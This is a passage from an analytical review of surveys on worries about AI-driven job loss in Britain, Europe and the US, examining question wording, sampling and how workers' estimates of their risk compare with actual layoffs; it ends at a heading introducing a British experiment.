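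Wanting to avoid AI is also a poor measure of whether people deliberately limit their use of it. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of UK adults said they did so.

### Are the worried people the ones who avoid AI?

The April report gives the share of workers who worry about their own job and the share who hardly use AI, but not how many are in both groups. The overlap could be almost complete or nonexistent, so the report can't show whether worried workers are more likely to avoid AI.

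Students and workers are about equally likely to worry about the economic impact of job losses (68% and 69%), but 77% of students use AI for their studies at least a few times a month, while only 46% of workers use it that often for their job. The report's chart shows another 19% of workers using it rarely and 29% never. The accompanying text gives 37% for the two together, but the chart's figures fit better with the researchers' count of 837 users among 1,215 workers. General worry therefore can't explain why students use AI so much more than workers, though it could still put off some people within each group. Students also differ from workers in age and in the kind of tasks they do.

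The researchers also asked about three things people may have done in response to AI:

| Have done this (%) | Students | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Taken training in how to use AI tools | 40 | 25 |
| Deliberately done a task without AI to keep up the skill | 55 | 41 |
| Sought out work that AI seems less likely to affect | 40 | 21 |

Students, the heavier users, were more likely to have done all three. Doing a task without AI is disengagement only for that task, and the people who do it may well use AI for everything else. The wording gives the motive as keeping up a skill, which someone might want to do because they fear for their job or just because they enjoy it.

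The survey has no questions about workers' effort or absence. Its closest measure of disengagement from work is looking for jobs that AI is less likely to affect, but people can look for a different kind of work while working as hard as ever.

When asked to name up to three barriers to using AI more widely, 23% of employers chose staff resistance, fewer than chose cost (29%) or concerns about risks such as errors and bias (36%). Employers can see that an employee won't use a tool, but they may be guessing at the reason.

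An earlier British survey does connect individuals' concerns with their use of AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* draws on a government tracker that surveyed about 9,200 people in 2023 and 2024. Among them, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly. The gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Concern about AI's effects on society was also a stronger predictor of women's use than of men's. But this concern covers much more than jobs, and the worries that stood out were not about employment.

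People may also want to avoid AI for political reasons. In *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, Desmarais mentions QuitGPT, a proposed boycott of ChatGPT that became much more popular after OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. A supporter of the boycott would presumably agree with "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI" even if they did not fear for anyone's job.

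### Students who would choose again, and parents who discourage

The researchers asked students to imagine choosing their first degree again, "thinking about the growing use of artificial intelligence". They found that 48% would choose the same degree, 30% would choose a different one, and 12% would not go to university.

Some students would regret their choice of subject even if AI didn't exist, and the survey has no comparison group who answered without the mention of AI. The closest comparison is with people who already have a degree, many of whom must have graduated before ChatGPT. Of these, 28% would choose a different degree and 13% would not go to university. These figures are so similar to the students' that much of the students' 30% may be regret they would have had anyway. The survey could have settled this by asking a random half of the students without mentioning AI.

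It is also unknown whether the students who would switch subjects would move towards AI or away from it. Swapping history for computer science would be a move towards it, while swapping graphic design for nursing would probably be a move away. Either way, they would still be studying. The 12% who would skip university come closer to giving up on study, but they were all still students when they answered.

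Parents can also pull back on behalf of their children. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about how AI will affect their children's careers, and 15% were excited. Far fewer had acted on this. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29:

- 31% had talked with their child about how AI might affect their career
- 30% had encouraged them to learn to use AI tools
- 29% had encouraged a career that AI seems less likely to affect
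- 26% had set limits on their child's use of AI
- 17% had discouraged them from using AI at all
- 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it

Parents were nearly twice as likely to encourage their child to learn AI tools as to discourage any use. Fathers were much more likely than mothers to have encouraged it (39% against 23%). Only the last of the six answers is clearly a retreat from a threat to jobs, since a parent who bans ChatGPT may be thinking of homework, privacy or screen time.

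### Could the questions have raised the alarm?

Some of these figures may be too high because the King's researchers used many agree/disagree items, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Some of the questions also suggested dramatic possibilities. For example, 22% of the public chose the answer that AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it will cause civil unrest, but probably few of them would have mentioned civil unrest unprompted.

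The most quoted example is the forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Asked how likely this was, 56% of the public said it was likely, but only 17% said "very likely". The report's heading, that most people agree with Amodei, is too strong, because most of those people chose only "fairly likely". The question as printed doesn't name him, so his authority is unlikely to have swayed anyone. He has since suggested that jobs will change and adapt.

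Only 25% of the public thought it likely that AI would eliminate 90 million jobs worldwide and create nearly twice as many, while 47% thought it unlikely. The researchers take this forecast from the World Economic Forum.

An American experiment tested whether reading a forecast makes people more worried. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together raised concern about technological unemployment, but the increase was modest. Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on worry by itself. If British respondents react in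 the same way, reading about Amodei's forecast could have slightly increased the worry in later answers, but could hardly account for 69%.

The King's researchers asked about job creation in two ways, which allows a check on how the agree/disagree format affects answers. When people had to choose between two opposing views, 17% of the public expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. When they could agree or disagree that AI will create new jobs to make up for those lost, 28% agreed. The share was also higher in the agree/disagree format among employers (66%, against 49%) and students (51%, against 33%). The two wordings differ slightly, but this is what one would expect if some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Because this statement was optimistic, the format made people look less alarmed.

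The bias should run the other way for gloomy statements, but the evidence suggests that it is small there. In the King's survey, 41% agreed that AI has more disadvantages than advantages. The ONS gave its random sample a balanced choice of more benefits, more risks or equal amounts of both, and 38% chose more risks.

The statement about avoiding AI has no such check. If one person in ten agreed with every statement, about 42% of the others would rather avoid AI and 37% would expect to use it, instead of 48% and 43%. The pattern would remain, but some of the people who seem torn between avoiding AI and using it would simply be agreeing with everything.

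## Eight European countries: who sees a threat and who sees an opportunity

The King's survey left it unclear how many people both fear AI and are keen on it. A study led by Florian Stoeckel, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, let people answer "both". In spring 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in the United Kingdom, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. On average, a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their own job security, a third as a threat and a third as both, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*.

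### Three answers and no "neither"

The University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* reports that, among 1,057 adults in Germany, 26% chose "threat", 37% "both" and 36% "opportunity". These add up to 99%, which leaves no room for "neither" or "don't know". People who expected AI to make no difference to their jobs either picked one of the three anyway or were left out of the percentages.

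There may be many people like him. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that in a representative British survey, 10% of workers expected to be winners from AI in their own work and 24% expected to be losers. The remaining two-thirds or so expected to be neither. Some of them would probably choose "both" from Stoeckel's three options because it comes closest to indifference.

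YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender, education and region, but it recruits from an opt-in panel and interviews online. People who are rarely online are unlikely to be on the panel or to use ChatGPT, so the study may overstate how many people use AI.

### Who chose "threat"

The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* adds detail on the 1,061 British respondents. These are the shares who chose "threat" alone:

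| Group | UK (%) | Germany (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 | 34 |
| Men | 34 | 20 |
| Professionals and managers | 24 | 14 |
| Administrative, sales and service workers | 39 | 27 |
| Manual workers | 35 | 30 |
| People without a degree | No clear difference | 31 |
| Graduates | No clear difference | 16 |
| Non-users of generative AI | 48 | 37 |
| Users of generative AI | 21 | 13 |

In each of the eight countries, the widest gap was between users and non-users. Even in Hungary, where this gap was smaller, 29% of non-users chose "threat", compared with 16% of users. Stoeckel stresses how consistent these divides are, but the overall mood can still differ greatly between countries. In a different nine-country survey, YouGov found people in English-speaking countries more negative about AI than those in Western Europe.

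In spring 2025, people over 30 were more likely than younger people to see a threat in every country, by about ten points in Italy and Austria. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, also reports that younger people were somewhat more optimistic about technology in a panel survey in 11 countries in 2024 and 2025. This age pattern may already be out of date. In a German survey from 2026, younger people were more concerned about their jobs than older people, and concern had risen in every occupational group within a year, according to the science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the European Commission has also found worry among younger workers. Either younger people changed their minds quickly, or they look more hopeful when a question offers "opportunity" as an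 answer.

### What the gaps can and can't explain

Exeter's figures compare groups on one characteristic at a time, whereas a regression would hold the others fixed. British users and non-users differ by 27 percentage points in how likely they are to choose "threat", but they probably also differ in age, occupation and much else.

Age alone can't explain the 27-point gap between users and non-users. About 69% of British adults in the survey didn't use generative AI, compared with 37% of those under 30. If a fifth of adults are under 30, under-30s make up about 41% of users and 11% of non-users. Even if people over 30 were ten points more likely to choose "threat", as in Italy and Austria, this would produce a gap of only about three points, though a finer breakdown by age might explain a bit more.

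A wide gap between two groups can still say little about individuals. One measure is the share of variation explained, which runs from 0 (knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer) to 1 (it predicts the answer perfectly). For two groups it is

w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)² / [p(1 − p)]

where w is the first group's share of the population, p₁ and p₂ are the shares in each group who chose "threat", and p is the share overall. For German non-users and users, p₁ is 0.37, p₂ is 0.13 and p is 0.26. For the two groups to average out at 0.26, w has to be about 0.54. This gives

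0.54 × 0.46 × 0.24² / (0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.07

The strongest predictor explains about 7% of the variation. By the same method, gender and having a degree explain about 2.5% each. If the three were unrelated, they would explain about 12% together, but the true figure is probably lower because users are more often men and graduates. Nearly nine-tenths of the variation would then come from other things, such as an employer's plans, experience of past lay-offs or hasty answers. The best guess for any particular German, user or non-user, is that they did not choose "threat", because even among non-users only 37% did.

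### Do people simply follow their interests?

One explanation for the gaps is that people see a threat if AI is likely to cost them work or pay. One way to test this is to look at how exposed their jobs are to AI. Data analysts, software developers and translators are highly exposed, while construction labourers and nursing aides are among the least exposed, according to *Who is afraid of AI?* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2026). *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market* (Nurski and Ruer, 2024) found that exposure in Europe is highest in jobs held by women, the highly educated and the young. If people in more exposed jobs felt more threatened, all three groups should have been more likely to choose "threat" in Stoeckel's survey. Women were more likely to do so in most countries, but young people and German graduates were less likely to.

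A defender of the self-interest account could reply that exposure includes work that AI speeds up. A lawyer who can draft contracts twice as fast, for example, may earn more. The reply is fair, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers say in advance who is likely to gain.

In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by some 1.6 million users in 117 countries between its release and 1 February 2023. The researchers identified users' occupations and how much their work relies on writing, programming or mathematics. They expected people who program or analyse data to see ChatGPT mainly as a help, and people who write for a living to see it more as a replacement. Consistent with this, users in technical occupations joined the discussion earlier and were more positive, while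 those in writing occupations joined later and were more sceptical.

This is better evidence for self-interest than exposure scores are, since software developers and translators both score high on exposure. But opposing ChatGPT isn't the same as fearing for one's job. A novelist, for example, may object to it because of copyright. Programmers also tend to know more about new software than writers do, so familiarity could explain the same result. Separating the two explanations would require looking at people who know the technology well and still expect to lose from it.

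A newer survey seems to contradict Stoeckel's on occupation. In Stoeckel's survey, professionals and managers were the least likely to choose "threat". In *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), however, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works.

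Part of the difference comes from the categories. Jacobs counts clerical and sales workers as white-collar, while in Stoeckel's British figures they belong to the group most likely to see a threat. India also contributes. If each country supplied about the same number of workers, Indians made up nearly three in ten of Jacobs's white-collar workers but about one in seven of the manual and service workers. If Indians in both groups were 20 points more likely than others to expect replacement, that would add about three points to the 12-point gap. The rest may be because white-collar workers became more worried in the year between the surveys. In Britain, graduates were the more worried group by April 2026.

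Green and colleagues tested the self-interest account most directly, by comparing British workers' expectations with experts' estimates of how exposed their occupations were. The two were correlated, but education, gender, age and employment sector also mattered. Workers seem to have some idea of the risk in their line of work, but occupation alone doesn't explain who expects to win or lose.

### Skill and familiarity

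Another explanation is that people fear what they don't know. In Britain 18% of frequent users chose "threat", compared with 49% of non-users. Surveys that asked about AI more broadly had similar results. *Prevalence and acceptance of generative AI in Germany and in German workplaces*, by bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, found that German internet users who rated their own knowledge of AI as high were more likely to emphasise its opportunities. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. The use of AI among working people* (Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski, 2026) found that German workers who used AI frequently expected it to have better effects on working conditions and reported fewer negative reactions, including in their behaviour, to its introduction at work.

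Stoeckel's team is right to say only that familiarity "may" reduce fear, since the survey can't show whether use or optimism came first. Familiarity also doesn't always go with less fear. Jacobs found that workers in Denmark and India who use AI at work see it as less of a threat to society than non-users do, but rate the risk that it will automate their own job higher.

The results for British graduates also fit the familiarity account poorly. Graduates used AI more than non-graduates, which by itself should have made them less likely to see a threat, but there was no clear difference. Something else probably raised their sense of threat. The obvious candidate is their more exposed jobs, so both accounts may be partly right.

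The gap between users and non-users may also shrink even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that discussion of ChatGPT grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined it late, while early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. In August 2026, 44% of employed people in a European Central Bank survey used AI at work at least weekly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Many of the newer users may likewise have had doubts from the start, so a survey today could find more fear among users than Stoeckel did.

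### Outlook, politics and what people want from work

The third explanation is that people see AI as a threat if they are generally pessimistic about change or distrust the people in charge. Party support seems to fit this. Supporters of Reform UK and the German AfD, both far-right parties, were more likely to see a threat, while British Conservatives and German Christian Democrats were more likely to see an opportunity.

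Party loyalty may reflect other factors, though. In the US, Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans, but Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that this gap disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation. Fear could also shape political views. In two randomised experiments, British and American participants who saw AI described as replacing workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who saw it described as creating jobs (*Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, 2026).

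In Britain, 58% of people who called themselves working class chose "threat", compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. Occupation alone doesn't easily explain this 26-point gap, since the largest gap between occupational groups was 15 points. People who identify as working class may expect change to be bad for people like them. They may also have lower pay and savings, which make losing a job more dangerous. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports an American poll in which four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

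British tracker data in *Women Worry, Men Adopt* suggest that using AI is more closely tied to optimism about it than to worry about jobs. Among people who named job displacement as a risk of AI, 15% used generative AI frequently in private life, compared with roughly 18% of everyone and 31% of people optimistic about AI. (The paper gives identical figures for personal and societal optimism, so one set may be a copying error.) These comparisons don't adjust for age, and young people are much heavier users.

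Jacobs offers a way to look at outlook separately from income and occupation. Workers rated how important pay, benefits, purpose, learning, contributing to society, belonging, socialising and status were to their working life. Jacobs then sorted 6,224 of them by what they rated highest:

- 33% were "intrinsic" workers, who care most about purpose, learning and contributing
- 26% were "transactional" and put pay and benefits first
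- 23% put community at work first
- 17% were driven by status

About a third of the 6,224 workers had the same top score for two or three groups. Jacobs placed each of them in the tied group in which the fewest workers score that highly, and reports similar results without this rule. The groups were spread fairly evenly across incomes and occupations, so pay and type of job are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

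Community- and status-driven workers were more concerned about their own jobs, while transactional workers were the most concerned about AI's effects on society. Status-driven workers were less concerned about society. This suggests that perceived threat isn't mainly a result of being pessimistic, since pessimistic people should worry about both.

Workers who saw a greater threat from AI also tended to be less attached to their jobs. Jacobs asked workers what percentage of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit, starting with an offer of 60% and going up to 120%. The model predicts that an intrinsic worker who earns £50,000, sees an average threat from AI and is average in other respects would quit for 77.6% of her salary. For an otherwise identical worker who sees a threat one standard deviation higher, which on a bell curve puts her above about 84% of workers, it predicts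 74.2%, or about £1,700 a year less.

The difference is small, and workers who were already unhappy may both ask for less and expect the worst from AI. The whole model explains only 5% of the variation in the income people asked for, and it excludes the fifth of workers who refused every offer. Being willing to quit for a guaranteed income is also very different from actually withdrawing, since almost nobody receives such an offer.

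### What "both" does to the fearful and the hopeful

Sorting people into fearful and hopeful depends on what one does with the third who answered "both". For some British groups, Exeter gives the shares who chose "threat" and "opportunity". If the three answers cover everyone, as they do in Germany, the rest chose "both":

| UK, 2025 (%) | Threat | Both | Opportunity | Threat or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
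| Frequent users | 18 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Non-users | 49 | 34 | 17 | 83 |
| Professionals and managers | 24 | 35 | 41 | 59 |
| Administrative, sales and service workers | 39 | 36 | 25 | 75 |

If only the answer "threat" counts as fear, 18% of frequent users are fearful. If "both" counts too, half of them are. The gap between frequent users and non-users barely changes, from 31 points to 33. The definition therefore has little effect on comparisons between groups, but a large effect on how many people are reported as afraid.

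About a third of every group chose "both". This could happen if many people chose it out of indifference, which could be equally common in every group. It could also happen if people really were torn and the groups differed in how far they leaned towards threat or opportunity. A middle answer can be popular even when people can decline to judge. In the bidt survey of German internet users about AI in general, 46% said that opportunities and risks were balanced, and 11% were unable or unwilling to say.

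People who answer that AI is both a threat and an opportunity may be torn or indifferent, and the difference matters for disengagement. A translator may choose "both" because she fears losing clients to ChatGPT and uses it every day to keep up with competitors. A gardener may choose "both" because he hasn't thought much about it, and he doesn't use AI because he has no need for it. Asking separately how much of a threat and how much of an opportunity people see in AI would distinguish the two.

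## American workers who put a number on the risk

Stoeckel's survey shows who sees a threat, but not how large they think it is. Hartley and colleagues asked American workers to estimate the percent chance that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. They surveyed 25,146 people in six quarterly waves, from December 2024 to March 2026, and compared these estimates with what had happened to jobs.

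### Who got the question

The researchers didn't ask the question in the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used generative AI at work. They first asked everyone else in March 2026, except people who had never heard of generative AI, whose interview ended just before the question. The averages for non-users and for all workers therefore come from a single wave, or about 4,200 people if the six waves were similar in size, and can't show whether fear among non-users had been rising.

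The researchers drew respondents at random from the opt-in panel of Dynata, a market research company, so the respondents weren't a random sample of workers. The researchers weighted the answers to match the working population on age, sex, education and race.

### The average and the spread

| Group | Average chance of losing own job to generative AI within two years |
|---|---|
| All workers | 20% |
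| Use generative AI at work | 25% |
| Do not use it at work | 18% |
| In more exposed occupations | 21% |
| In less exposed occupations | 16% |

The researchers split occupations at the median exposure score. If the two groups were equal in size, their average would be 18.5%, not 20%, so either the more exposed group is much larger or some respondents are missing from the comparison.

The average was 20%, but 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the risk below 5%. Users averaged 25%, so the other 60% of them must have answered about 40% on average. The other 47% of non-users must have averaged about 35%. The two groups therefore differ mainly in how many people see a real risk at all, and less in how large those people think it is. One user in ten put the risk above 50%.

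Disagreement on this scale is normal for questions about losing a job. Kosar and van der Klaauw (2025), in *Workers’ Perceptions of Earnings Growth and Employment Risk*, used data that follow the same people over time and also found large differences between individuals.

Some of the high answers may come from people who weren't paying attention. If 5% of respondents typed in random numbers averaging 50%, and the overall average was 20%, the other 95% would have averaged 18.4%, so the careless answers would have raised the average by only 1.6 percentage points.

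### Is 20% a lot?

The figure covers two years, while most statistics on job loss cover one. A worker who faces the same risk q in each year keeps her job for both years with probability (1 − q)². If her two-year risk is 20%, then

(1 − q)² = 0.80, so q = 1 − √0.80 ≈ 0.106

or about 10.6% a year. The calculation assumes a steady risk. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly might instead see a 5% risk in the first year and 16% in the second, which also comes to 20%. And because people's answers vary so much, the average of their yearly risks would be somewhat higher than 10.6%, perhaps 12%.

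Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with several benchmarks, which don't agree with each other:

| Job loss from any cause | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| What workers expect, according to the introduction | 16–18% | One year |
| What workers expected in 2024, in a New York Fed survey | 13% | One year |
| What happened, in a US Census Bureau survey | 16% | One year |
| What happened in the same Census Bureau survey, according to the conclusion | Slightly under 20% | Two years |

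According to the introduction, fear of AI rivals the total risk of job loss that workers perceive, but this compares a two-year figure for AI with a one-year figure for the total. In yearly terms, the perceived risk from AI is 10.6%, against a total of 16–18%, or 13% on the New York Fed's measure. The fear of AI is still large, but clearly smaller than the total.

The two figures for actual job loss are hard to reconcile. If 16% of workers lose a job each year and fewer than 20% lose one over two years, at least three-quarters of those who lost a job in the second year must also have lost one in the first. It seems more likely that one of the figures is labelled with the wrong period.

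The best benchmark is the New York Fed's monthly survey, in which workers estimate their chance of losing their job within twelve months for any reason. Connect Money's *Workers Feel Secure in Current Jobs but Less Confident About Finding New* reports 13.8% for February, the reading nearest to March 2026. Together, the two surveys imply that generative AI accounts for about three-quarters of the job loss workers expect.

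It seems unlikely that workers simply added a 10.6% risk from AI to their normal estimate of the risk of losing their job. The median reading since 2013 is 13.4%, according to CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations*, so the total risk has barely changed since long before ChatGPT. Adding the AI risk to that median would bring the total to about 22.5%, above even the 20.9% of April 2020, when the pandemic had just begun.

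Workers may think AI will take jobs they would have lost anyway for other reasons. It seems more likely that naming one cause in a question raises people's estimates of that risk, because it brings to mind a danger they would hardly have considered. The samples also differ, since the New York Fed surveys a nationally representative panel of household heads. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would show how much the wording matters.

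Workers' beliefs about layoffs can be inaccurate even when no cause is named. *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk* (Lehner, Talesara and Wickard, 2025) compares the beliefs of unemployed Austrians with official records. The job seekers preferred firms with fewer past layoffs but were often wrong about which firms those were.

### What had happened to jobs by 2025

To compare fear with outcomes, Hartley and colleagues looked at how occupations changed after ChatGPT's release. Suppose job advertisements for paralegals fell by 20% and those for roofers by 12%. Rising interest rates could have affected both, so the method ignores the shared fall and looks at the remaining difference of 8 points. It then tests whether such differences grow with exposure to AI. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and the equation is

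y = a + d + b × (E × Post) + e

Here y is the outcome for one occupation in one month, a is a constant for the occupation, d is a constant for the month and E is the occupation's exposure score. Post is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, and e is the part of the outcome the other terms don't explain. The main number is b, which measures how much more the outcome changed in a fully exposed occupation than in one with no exposure.

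The researchers estimated b for 85 groups of occupations and converted it into predicted use of AI at work. The table shows the estimated effect of ten percentage points more predicted use:

| Outcome | Months covered | Estimate | Larger effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | February 2021 to February 2025 | 2.7% fewer | Falls of more than about 8% |
| Share of workers who become unemployed each month | February 2021 to November 2025 | 0.14 points more | Rises of more than about 0.37 points |

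Neither estimate is significantly different from zero. The estimate for workers who leave the labour force altogether is smaller still.

When the researchers replaced their exposure score with one from Anthropic, job advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of exposure. They distrust this result because Anthropic's score reflects how people actually use AI, and firms already in trouble may push their staff to use it. The objection is reasonable, but the researchers also write that their null results hold under an alternative measure of exposure, which is true for layoffs but not for job advertisements.

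The null result for layoffs is also weaker than it sounds. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed each month, so an extra 0.37 points would be a rise of a third. Over two years, it would add up to about 8.5% of workers, and even the estimate of 0.14 points, which may be chance, would add up to about 3%. In the survey, workers in more exposed occupations put their two-year risk five points higher than workers in less exposed ones. If the two groups differ by about ten points in predicted use, the layoff data can't rule out a gap that large.

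The design also can't detect an effect that is the same in every occupation, because the monthly constants absorb it, though national figures can. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of payrolls, and that new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest level on record in November. That monthly rate is roughly 11% a year, so total layoffs would have to about double for the average worker's fear to come true on top of ordinary layoffs.

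Timing is a bigger problem for the abstract's claim that the fears "are not borne out". Most workers gave their forecast in March 2026, and it runs to March 2028. The layoff data end in November 2025, before the forecast period began, so they can't show that the forecast is wrong, only that workers weren't reacting to a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations. The researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their own experience with AI.

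### Few layoffs, little hiring

The labour market since then has been bad mainly for people looking for work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026), economists at the US central bank, find that since language models arrived, the chance of finding a job has fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI in industries that have adopted it than for other workers. These exposed workers' chance of losing a job has changed about as much as everyone else's. Ahn and Carollo also see recent signs of recovery in hiring for them.

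*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that finds the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth in 2005–19 would predict. The report attributes the gap to hiring that didn't happen, and its researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* reviews studies with similar findings. Job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT.

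Young workers are the most disputed case. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) document weaker employment among early-career workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, but describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of cause and effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

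The two-year question misses much of this because it asks only about losing a job. An accountant may be confident of keeping her job and still be more worried than before, because she'd struggle to find another. In February 2026, workers put the chance of finding a new job within three months of losing one at 44%, close to the lowest figure in the New York Fed's series. *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* (Derby, 2026) reports that by October workers saw a better chance of finding a new job, but also a higher, though still fairly low, chance of losing one. Expectations of higher national unemployment were the highest since April 2020.

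Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to start displacing workers on a larger scale after 2027, Lichtenberg reports. If they are right, some workers in the survey will have misjudged only the timing.

### Workers who say AI cost them a job

In *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed American adults, conducted from 30 July to 4 August 2026. YouGov asked whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, 95% said no, and the rest weren't sure. About 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had got a promotion because of AI.

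Three per cent over a little more than three and a half years is under 1% a year, far below the 10.6% that workers expect. But Dixon surveyed only people with a job, which excludes anyone who lost theirs to AI and was still looking for another. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time. Even if every unemployed person had lost their last job to AI, the share would be about 7% of the labour force, or 2% a year. That upper limit leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but AI is very unlikely to have caused all unemployment, so the true figure is probably much closer to 3% than to 7%.

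The 3% could also be too high, because careless answers in an opt-in panel can inflate such a small share. Workers often don't know why they lost a job. A manager may blame AI for cuts that had more to do with weak sales, or not mention AI when it was the reason.

### Why heavier users are more afraid

Among people who use generative AI at work, those who use it more see a greater risk of losing their job to it. Workers who use it ten more hours a week put that risk 3.2 percentage points higher on average, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. Hartley and colleagues compared workers in the same broad occupational group and adjusted for age, gender, race and education.

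The effect is modest for the median user, who spends five hours a week with AI. At the same rate, those five hours would account for only 1.6 points of the seven-point gap between users and non-users. Much of the rest may arise because users hold different jobs from non-users.

The researchers' explanation is that workers learn what AI can replace by using it. Someone who watches a program do the core of her job sees that it could do without her, while someone who uses it to polish emails sees a helpful assistant. Their evidence comes from the tasks that people use AI for. They split users at the median fear and compared the two halves:

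| Uses AI at work for | More fearful half | Less fearful half |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

The explanation fits programming well enough, but the gap there is only four points. The gap for writing is much larger, but it doesn't show that writing with AI reassures people. Lawyers and secretaries are both among the occupations that most often use AI for writing, yet lawyers who use AI put their risk at 10.9% on average, and secretaries who use it put theirs at 27.7%. The whole survey included only 69 lawyers and 26 secretaries, but these averages suggest that the job matters more than the task. Lawyers need a licence, and a court won't accept a chatbot in their place. Software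 developers who use AI put their risk at 26.4%, barely above the 25% for all users, although many of them must have seen it write code.

Maintaining equipment and speaking are odd uses for a chatbot, so some respondents may have answered carelessly. Someone who clicks through a survey at random will tick unlikely tasks and enter a higher probability than most people do. If they also enter a large number of hours (the survey accepted up to 168 a week), their answers will create a link between use and fear. Some of the survey's other results also look strange. For example, 74% of construction supervisors said they used generative AI at work, compared with 68% of people in computer occupations. The survey included an attention check that told respondents to pick purple as the colour of grass, which should have caught some of the careless ones.

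A survey with a better sample finds a more complicated pattern. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the New York Fed's panel and asked workers who had some contact with AI whether it made them more productive. The share who were worried about losing their job to AI, after adjustment for income, age, industry and other traits, was:

- 6.4% among those who strongly disagreed that AI made them more productive
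- 21.2% among those who were neutral
- 6.1% among those who strongly agreed

The last group also reported handing over the most tasks to AI. If watching AI do their work frightened people, this group should be among the most worried. But they made up only 6% of the sample, so the estimate for them is rough. The neutral group was also the most likely to report new and unmanageable expectations at work (19%), and some of these workers may fear falling behind colleagues who get more out of the tool.

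The share of workers in the Boston Fed survey who said they were worried roughly doubled, from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. Most still did not say they were worried, but three months later the workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put the risk at one in five on average.

Employers could also explain the link between use and fear. A company that plans to cut staff may tell those who remain to use AI more, which would raise both their hours with it and their fear. The researchers distrusted Anthropic's exposure score because of this same problem, which applies equally to their own result about hours. Comparing people within an occupational group also doesn't fully separate exposed workers from safe ones, since "legal occupations" includes both paralegals and judges.

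Fear could also come first, if workers who feel threatened use AI more in order to keep up.

In the European survey, users were much less likely than non-users to see a threat, which seems to be the reverse of the American pattern, but both findings can be right. A programmer might give herself a 25% chance of losing her job to AI and still call it an opportunity because she expects to earn more if she keeps the job or finds another, while a non-user might put the chance at 10% and call AI a threat.

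Surveying each person only once can't show which of these accounts is right. A British experiment tests the researchers' account directly by randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT.

The American figures suggest that fear isn't driving the most fearful users away from the tool. They show much less about workers who don't use AI, whose average of 18% could include some people who avoid it out of fear, along with many roofers and cooks who have never had a reason to try it.

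## A British experiment: does using ChatGPT make people fear for their jobs?

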